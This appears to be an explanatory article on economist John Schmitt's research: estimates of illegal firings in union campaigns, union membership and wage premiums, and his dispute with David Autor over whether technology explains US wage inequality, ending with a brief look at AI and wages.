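Christlieb and King's other main objection was to the 51 percent figure. LaLonde and Meltzer had based it on 204 cases from 1955 and 202 from 1980, all of which the NLRB had ruled on. Schmitt and Zipperer applied it to cases from decades later, most of which were settled. As an alternative, Christlieb and King cited a search of the NLRB's internal database by the Center for Union Facts, a group that campaigns against unions. The search found only 62 reinstatement cases from election campaigns in 2005, compared with about 530 under the 51 percent assumption. Christlieb and King had not checked the database themselves.

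The choice of cases changes the results for 2005 enormously:

| Method | Supporters fired | Activists fired, if they are 10% of supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Schmitt and Zipperer | 1.8% | 18% |
| Schmitt and Zipperer, with card-check adjustment | 1.4% | 14% |
| Christlieb and King, rulings only | 0.22% | 2.2% |
| Christlieb and King, database count | 0.21% | 2.1% |
| Christlieb and King, both changes | 0.13% | 1.3% |

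The database count probably misses many cases. Of the 62 cases counted, 39 ended in a ruling, which is 30 percent of all cases with rulings, and 23 ended in a settlement, which is less than 3 percent of all settled cases. Campaign firings are unlikely to be so rare among settlements, so NLRB staff may not have recorded the link to a campaign when a case settled. McNicholas, Poydock and colleagues (2019), including Zipperer, noted in the EPI report *Unlawful* that the NLRB does not systematically track which charges arise during election campaigns.

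If the 30 percent share applies to every case, the 2005 firing rate was about 1 percent. Under Schmitt and Zipperer's other assumptions, that means about one activist in ten was fired. This estimate is rough but more plausible than either side's. Christlieb and King admitted that they did not know the true rate either.

### Later counts of firing charges

Schmitt and Zipperer also estimated that employers illegally fired someone in 26 percent of union elections from 2001 to 2007. They divided the number of campaign cases by the number of elections, which assumes each case came from a different election.

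McNicholas and colleagues instead matched individual records. For each of 3,620 elections and election petitions from 2016 and 2017, they looked for charges against the same employer in the same city. They found a charge of illegal firing for 19.9 percent of the elections and petitions, or 29.6 percent under a broader definition that includes related kinds of retaliation. A charge is only an accusation, which NLRB staff then investigate. Some matches may also be wrong, since a large employer can face a charge that has nothing to do with the election.

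The closeness of these figures to Schmitt and Zipperer's 26 percent is a reason to doubt that older estimate. It counts only cases that ended in an offer of reinstatement, and accusations should be much more common than such cases. An earlier study also gives reason to doubt it. Kate Bronfenbrenner, a labor researcher, found firing charges in 17 percent of a sample of elections from 1999 to 2003, while Schmitt and Zipperer's estimates for those years average 22 percent. But the union organizers she surveyed reported firings in 34 percent of campaigns. Either many firings never reach the NLRB or organizers overstate them, as Christlieb and King had argued about her previous survey.

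*Illegal firings charges occur in up to a quarter of union elections*, from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), reports that 14 to 24 percent of union elections from 2020 to 2022 involved charges of illegal firing. These figures are not safe to rely on because they appear to come from a fact sheet that EPI withdrew over inaccuracies in the underlying data, as announced in *EPI retracts fact sheet on employer violations in union elections*. EPI referred readers to its earlier research and promised to update the data.

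### The wait for a first contract

A union that wins an election still has to negotiate a contract before it can deliver higher pay. Schmitt's later work at the Economic Policy Institute includes *Workers are winning union elections* (2023), a fact sheet on how long those negotiations take. No government agency collects the figures, so the fact sheet brings together four studies by other researchers.

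In the largest study, John-Paul Ferguson followed more than 8,000 union victories from 1999 to 2004 and found that 44 percent had produced no contract within a year of certification. Bronfenbrenner found that 52 percent of unions had no contract after one year and 30 percent had none after three. In a study of 226 elections held in 2018, 63 percent of unions had no contract after a year. Bloomberg Law put the average wait for a contract at 465 days, and at more than 500 days in 2020–22. Its sample includes only signed contracts, so it leaves out unions that never got one.

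Employers have an incentive to stall. The law requires them to bargain in good faith but not to reach an agreement. After a year, they can challenge the union's right to represent the workers, and by then many of the people who voted for it may have left. The researchers who studied the 2018 elections found longer delays where employers had used illegal tactics. This doesn't prove that the tactics caused the delays, since an employer willing to break the law would probably bargain hard anyway.

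The fact sheet recommends the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act, a bill that would make employers start bargaining within 10 days of a union's request. If the two sides had no agreement after 90 days, either could ask for a federal mediator. If 30 days of mediation also failed, arbitrators would impose a two-year contract.

### Union membership and pay in 2026

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026), 10.0 percent of American employees belonged to a union in 2025, compared with 20.1 percent in 1983. The 14.7 million members in 2025 were split almost evenly between government and private employers, but the membership rate was 32.9 percent in government and 5.9 percent in the private sector.

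Two of Schmitt's employers described the same survey differently. The Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR) published *Union Membership Stagnated in 2025*, while the Economic Policy Institute (EPI) published *Union membership rose in 2025*. The membership rate rose by 0.1 percentage points, from 9.9 percent. A government shutdown prevented the October survey, and CEPR found that omitting October from earlier years' data could shift the rate by about as much, so "stagnated" is the safer reading. EPI also highlighted a rise in the share of federal workers with union representation, from 29.9 to 31.1 percent. CEPR found that federal membership and coverage fell late in the year, after the Trump administration moved to end most federal union contracts and cut staff.

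Full-time union members had median earnings of $1,404 a week in 2025, about 20 percent more than the $1,174 for nonunion workers. That comparison doesn't adjust for differences in jobs, age or location. *The case for tripling union membership* (Shierholz, McNicholas and colleagues, 2026) puts the premium for similar workers at around 15 to 20 percent historically, with the largest gains at the bottom and middle of the pay range. Schmitt's estimate of 11.9 percent is below that range, but excluding the filled-in wages raises it to 15.7 percent.

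Shierholz and colleagues also argue that unions raise pay at nonunion firms, which have to compete for workers or want to keep a union out. If so, comparing union with nonunion workers understates how much unions raise wages. But few of the low-paid workers who would gain most from a union have one. In restaurants and bars, 1.8 percent of employees were union members in 2025.

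## Why did he argue that technology does not explain wage inequality?

Schmitt accepts that technology changes which jobs people do. But he argued that this doesn't explain why American pay became more unequal after 1979, because the changes in jobs don't match the changes in pay. He made the case most fully in *Don't Blame the Robots* (2013), written with Lawrence Mishel, then president of EPI, and Heidi Shierholz, an economist there. The three tested the two main theories that connect computers with inequality. They found serious problems with both, but these did not rule out technology in general as a cause.

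### Two theories about computers and pay

According to the older theory, skill-biased technological change, new technology makes employers want more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. In the usual version, computers make college graduates more productive, so employers want more of them. The pay gap between graduates and other workers widens if the supply of graduates grows more slowly than demand, and stays the same if supply keeps pace.

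Schmitt had criticized this theory with Mishel and Jared Bernstein in 1997. They argued that if computers were hurting the least skilled, the gap between middle and low pay should have kept widening as computers spread. But that gap stopped growing around 1986 or 1987, while the top tenth of earners pulled away from nearly everyone else. Between 1989 and 1995, wages fell for workers without college degrees as a group, and they made up about three-quarters of the workforce. The economist David Howell had pointed out that inequality rose fastest between 1979 and 1982, before personal computers had changed most workplaces.

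The MIT economists David Autor and Daron Acemoglu later raised similar objections. They also found that the older theory predicted a much larger rise in graduates' relative pay after about 1992 than occurred. They developed an alternative, the tasks framework, from a 2003 paper by Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane.

The tasks framework sorts work by what people do. Computers follow explicit rules, so they can replace people in routine tasks such as bookkeeping and repetitive assembly. They assist with abstract tasks, such as a lawyer's search through old cases. They do little to change manual service work such as cleaning or cooking, which requires people to adapt to their surroundings. Because routine jobs tend to pay mid-level wages, employment should shrink in middle-wage jobs and grow in high-wage and low-wage ones, a pattern economists call job polarization.

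The framework can explain pay only if several more steps hold. Computers must change the demand for tasks, and that must change how many people work in each occupation, then what each occupation pays, and finally the overall distribution of wages. If software replaces clerks but not cleaners, for example, clerks' pay should fall relative to cleaners' pay, and the 50/10 gap should narrow. Mishel and colleagues complained that supporters of the theory had mostly shown that jobs and wages both polarized in the 1990s, without checking the steps in between.

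### Middle-wage jobs were already disappearing

The share of jobs in middle-wage occupations, mainly in offices, sales and factories, fell from 65.7 percent in 1959 to 60.6 percent in 1979 and 48.0 percent in 2007. Mishel and colleagues used CPS data to compare these shifts with changes in the wage gaps. The job columns below show annual changes in the share of total employment, in percentage points, and the gap columns show approximate annual percentage changes.

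| Period | High-wage jobs | Middle-wage jobs | Low-wage service jobs | 90/50 gap | 50/10 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–79 | +0.40 | −0.34 | −0.06 | +0.34 | −1.18 |
| 1979–89 | +0.51 | −0.58 | +0.07 | +0.72 | +1.52 |
| 1989–2000 | +0.45 | −0.45 | 0.00 | +0.54 | −0.61 |
| 2000–07 | +0.27 | −0.46 | +0.19 | +0.57 | +0.01 |

The gap between median wages and wages at the 10th percentile (the 50/10 gap) narrowed in the 1970s, widened sharply in the 1980s and narrowed again in the 1990s, while middle-wage jobs shrank throughout. Schmitt (2013) wrote in a blog post that it is hard to blame "something that didn't change" for a change in inequality.

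That overstates how steady the trend was. Middle-wage occupations' share of employment fell by 2.2 percentage points in the 1960s and 2.9 in the 1970s, but by about 4.5 per decade after 1979. The argument is also weaker against the older theory, in which steady growth in demand for graduates can widen pay gaps if the supply of graduates grows more slowly, as it did in the 1980s. It works best against the tasks framework's explanation of the 50/10 gap, because that gap changed direction twice with no matching change in jobs.

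Supporters of the framework say there was a matching change, because low-wage service jobs grew faster in the 1990s. In census data, these jobs' share of employment rose 1.0 percentage point in that decade, compared with 0.3 in the 1980s, but the CPS shows no gain in the 1990s. The difference may come from new government occupation codes, which affected the CPS in 2003 and the census between 1990 and 2000. In the October 2013 draft of *Assessing the Job Polarization Explanation of Growing Wage Inequality*, Mishel, Schmitt and Shierholz estimated that the new codes alone added 1.0 point to the service share of employment in the CPS. A similar effect in the census would account for its entire gain in the 1990s.

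They removed these jumps by replacing the change in each year of new codes with the average change in the years around it. In the adjusted data, jobs polarized in both the 1980s and the 1990s, although low-wage workers lost ground to the middle in the 1980s and gained on it in the 1990s.

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), Autor called the paper "for the most part extremely careful" but said these adjustments produced job patterns that "appear anomalous". He agreed that nobody can get fully consistent counts of occupations over several decades. Jennifer Hunt and Ryan Nunn later supported Schmitt on this point, concluding in *Is Employment Polarization Informative About Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?* (2019) that the earlier growth of low-wage occupations came from changes in the codes.

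### Jobs and pay in the 2000s

The dispute over codes matters less for the 2000s, because Autor's own charts showed no polarization then. Between 2000 and 2007, employment grew in low-wage occupations and was flat or falling in middle- and high-wage ones. If changes in employment drove pay, low-wage workers' pay should have risen relative to that of middle-wage workers, whose pay should have kept pace with that of high-wage workers.

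Neither happened. Schmitt reported in the Economic Policy Institute's *Job polarization in the 2000s?* that real wages grew by 2.6 percent at the 10th percentile, 2.5 percent at the 50th and 7.6 percent at the 90th. He was replying to Dylan Matthews, a *Washington Post* blogger who had criticized the paper and, by Schmitt's account, had focused on its treatment of the 1990s. Schmitt argued that the more recent decade mattered more for policy. That is reasonable, though a theory that fails for the 2000s could still be right about the 1990s.

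Service occupations such as cleaning, food preparation and child care show the mismatch most clearly. Their average real wage rose 15.2 percent between 1995 and 2000, while their share of employment barely changed. It then fell 6.2 percent between 2000 and 2007, while their share grew by more than a percentage point.

Mishel and colleagues also tested the links for all occupations. They ranked occupations by 1979 pay, divided them into 100 groups and compared changes in employment with changes in pay. In each of the three periods from 1979 to 2007, employment changes accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in pay changes. The link from occupational pay to overall wages was also weak. Changes in occupational pay accounted for 11.7 percent of the variation in overall wage changes in the 1980s and less than 3 percent after that.

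These results rule out the simple explanation that pay rises in growing occupations and falls in shrinking ones. They don't rule out technology as a cause of wage inequality, because pay depends on how many people want a job as well as how many workers employers want to hire. If software eliminates clerical jobs and the clerks apply for cleaning jobs, employment in cleaning can rise while pay stays flat or falls.

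### Inequality within occupations

If technology works by raising pay in some occupations and lowering it in others, inequality should grow mainly between occupations. Mishel and colleagues tested this using the variance of wages, the average squared distance from the mean.

Suppose two cashiers earn $10 and $14 an hour, and two accountants earn $26 and $30. The overall average is $20. Cashiers average $12 and accountants average $28, each $8 from the overall average, so the variance between occupations is 8², or 64. Each worker's wage is $2 from the average for their occupation, so the variance within occupations is 2², or 4. The total variance is 68.

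If both accountants get a $4 raise, the variance between occupations rises to 100 and the variance within them stays at 4. The tasks framework predicts this kind of change. If instead the cashiers earn $8 and $16 and the accountants earn $24 and $32, the variance within occupations rises to 16 and the variance between them stays at 64. Inequality grows even though neither occupation's average pay changes.

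Mishel and colleagues made a similar calculation for more than 250 occupations. They used the logarithm of wages, so that gaps count in percentage terms, and controlled for age, region, marital status and race. Differences between occupations accounted for these shares of the rise in variance:

| Period | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–89 | 47% | 53% |
| 1989–2000 | 33% | 6% |
| 2000–07 | 17% | 10% |

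Over the whole period, pay differences between occupations accounted for about 38 percent of the increase in wage inequality among men and 34 percent among women, so most of the increase had other sources. But occupational differences accounted for about half of the increase in the 1980s, when inequality rose fastest.

The claim that occupations became less important is sensitive to changes in the survey. The draft includes a check that leaves out two years in which the survey changed. In that check, the share of women's wage variance that occupations explained rose by 1.5 percentage points between 1989 and 2000, instead of falling by 2.8. The decline after 2000 doesn't depend on those years.

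Part of the growth in inequality within occupations also came from changes in who was working. Pay varies more among older workers, so an aging workforce can raise inequality even if employers pay each kind of worker as before. After adjusting for such changes, Mishel and colleagues found that rising inequality among similar workers in the same occupation accounted for only 25.5 percent of the increase for men between 1989 and 2000, but more than half for women. Between 2000 and 2007, it accounted for about 56 percent for both.

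Even where inequality grew within occupations, technology may have been a cause. An accountant who masters new software may earn more than a colleague who doesn't, without changing the number of accountants. James Bessen's *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016) found that heavier computer use was associated with substantially more wage inequality within occupations, which he linked to the cost of learning new skills. The variance results are good evidence against explanations based on shifts between occupations, but they can't separate the effects of technology and policy on inequality within occupations.

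### The policy explanation

*Don't Blame the Robots* acknowledged that "technological forces may be behind observed changes in the wage distribution", but argued that the tasks framework did not capture them. It also said that technology had greatly changed the mix of jobs and raised employers' demand for education, but that workers had gained enough education to meet that demand. EPI's press release had a less careful headline, *Technological Change and Occupational Trends Do Not Explain Wage Inequality*.

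They attributed the wider pay gaps mainly to weaker unions, a lower real minimum wage, high unemployment, globalization and industry deregulation. Most of these reduce workers' bargaining power, and governments can influence all of them. But the paper did not test this explanation, and showing that one theory of technology fails doesn't show that policy is responsible.

The evidence is strongest for the minimum wage's effect on the 50/10 gap. Congress left the federal minimum at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990, while inflation cut its value by more than a quarter. Women were more likely than men to earn close to the minimum. Between 1979 and 1988, women's real wages fell 17 percent at the 10th percentile and rose 8 percent at the median, so their 50/10 gap rose from 1.47 to 1.91. Men's gap grew much less. Both the timing and the larger change among women fit the minimum-wage explanation.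 However, Autor, Alan Manning and Christopher Smith (2016) found that the minimum wage had a substantially smaller effect on inequality in the lower half than earlier research had suggested.

The minimum wage can't explain why high earners pulled away from the middle. The decline of unions may explain part of it, since Schmitt's estimates show that unions raise pay more in the middle than at the top. Bruce Western and Jake Rosenfeld (2011) estimated that union decline accounted for between a fifth and a third of the growth in hourly wage inequality from 1973 to 2007. That is a large effect, but most of the increase had other causes.

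Schmitt returned to the subject at EPI with Elise Gould and Josh Bivens in *America's Slow-Motion Wage Crisis* (2018). They described four decades of slow and unequal wage growth, even as the workforce became older and better educated. This pattern makes a general shortage of skills a less plausible explanation, because more education and experience should have raised pay. The pattern is weaker evidence about which policies held pay down, since several changed at the same time.

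In the October draft, Mishel and colleagues suggested that low unemployment and a 20 percent increase in the minimum wage explained the raises in service occupations in the late 1990s at least as plausibly as technology did. Autor, on the other side of the debate, also came to see a tight labor market as necessary for those raises.

### Autor's answer

In his 2014 paper, Autor argued that job polarization does not necessarily polarize wages. Someone who loses a clerical job can become a cleaner with little training, but needs years of study to become a doctor. New workers therefore hold down pay in growing low-wage occupations much more than in growing professional ones. He had a "strong hunch" that this explained wages in the 2000s, when jobs were scarce and displaced middle-wage workers competed for service work. In the late 1990s, employers had too few applicants and had to raise pay.

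In the Economic Policy Institute's *Broadening Agreement That Job Polarization Wasn’t Present in the United States* (2014), Mishel welcomed Autor's *Polanyi’s Paradox* as an admission that jobs had not polarized in the 2000s and that job shifts don't reliably predict wages. His reading was partly fair, but Autor still held that computers had "strongly contributed to employment polarization". Mishel also attributed two quoted conclusions to Autor that match headings in *Don't Blame the Robots* almost word for word. He objected, too, that a larger supply of workers can't explain why inequality grew within occupations. Lisa Lynch, in her commentary on *Polanyi’s Paradox*, called Autor's account of disappearing middle-skill jobs "compelling" but found its implications for future wages less clear.

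Autor's version fits the 1990s and 2000s better than the simple version, but it is harder to test. If the number of low-wage jobs grows, their pay can rise or fall depending on how many people are looking for work. Researchers would need to measure the supply of workers separately to learn how much of the change in pay technology caused.

Autor and Schmitt also disagreed about less-educated workers. Among workers with no more than a high school education, the share in service jobs rose from 13.7 percent in 1979 to 20.3 percent in 2007. Autor saw this as clear evidence that workers were moving out of routine jobs. Mishel and colleagues replied that the group had shrunk from 58.4 to 38.9 percent of the workforce, so even a fixed number of service jobs would make up a larger share of its employment. They calculated that growth in service jobs accounted for only about 30 percent of the change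 between 1979 and 1999. Their arithmetic is right, but it doesn't explain why these workers kept service jobs while losing factory and office jobs, and automation is one plausible reason.

The two sides agree more about causes than the title *Don't Blame the Robots* suggests. Autor listed weaker unions, the lower minimum wage, trade and tax policy among the important influences on jobs and pay, but added that they are hard to separate from technology. For example, computers made it easier for firms to manage production abroad, and foreign competition then weakened unions at home. Mishel and colleagues counted offshoring as globalization even when cheaper communications made it possible, so part of their disagreement with Autor comes from how each side defines technology.

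### Later evidence on automation

Schmitt had written that anyone who still blamed technology needed a new theory that fit the 2000s. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, of Boston University, have since offered one. When they published research on industrial robots in 2017, the Economic Policy Institute replied that there was "so little evidence" that automation was to blame for weak wages and inequality. Their 2022 paper, *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, is much harder to dismiss.

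Acemoglu and Restrepo compared groups of workers defined by characteristics such as education, age and sex, rather than by occupation. They estimated how much of each group's work had been automated, based on the industries and routine jobs in which its members had worked. Groups that lost more tasks had slower wage growth or falling wages. These task losses accounted for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in pay differences between groups from 1980 to 2016, and the relationship held after they controlled for the decline of unions.

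This approach avoids the main weakness that Schmitt found in the tasks framework. A factory worker who loses a job to a machine and becomes a security guard may earn less for years, even if guards' pay doesn't change. Comparing groups of workers can capture that loss, which comparing occupations can miss. But the 50 to 70 percent estimate covers only differences between groups, so it doesn't show that automation caused most of the growth in inequality among all workers. Policy may still explain part of that growth, as Schmitt argued, but his doubts about the tasks framework no longer justify treating technology as a minor cause.

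### Artificial intelligence

Schmitt does not appear to have published a view on how AI will affect pay. The nearest statement from EPI is a 2024 report by Bivens and Ben Zipperer, *Unbalanced Labor Market Power Is What Makes Technology—Including AI—Threatening to Workers*, whose title applies the bargaining-power argument to AI. Early research on AI's effects is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen relative to other workers, while pay had changed little. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found almost no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours in Denmark.

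*Don't Blame the Robots* can't show how AI will affect wage inequality, because its data end in 2007 and the theory it tested concerned computers that follow explicit rules. In 2014, Autor still listed writing a persuasive paragraph as a task that programmers could not automate, because nobody could spell out the rules for it. AI systems now write prose and software, so they can do some of the abstract work that earlier computers only helped people do. If they reduce demand for highly paid professionals, they could narrow the 90/50 wage gap, the opposite of what the tasks framework predicted for earlier computers.
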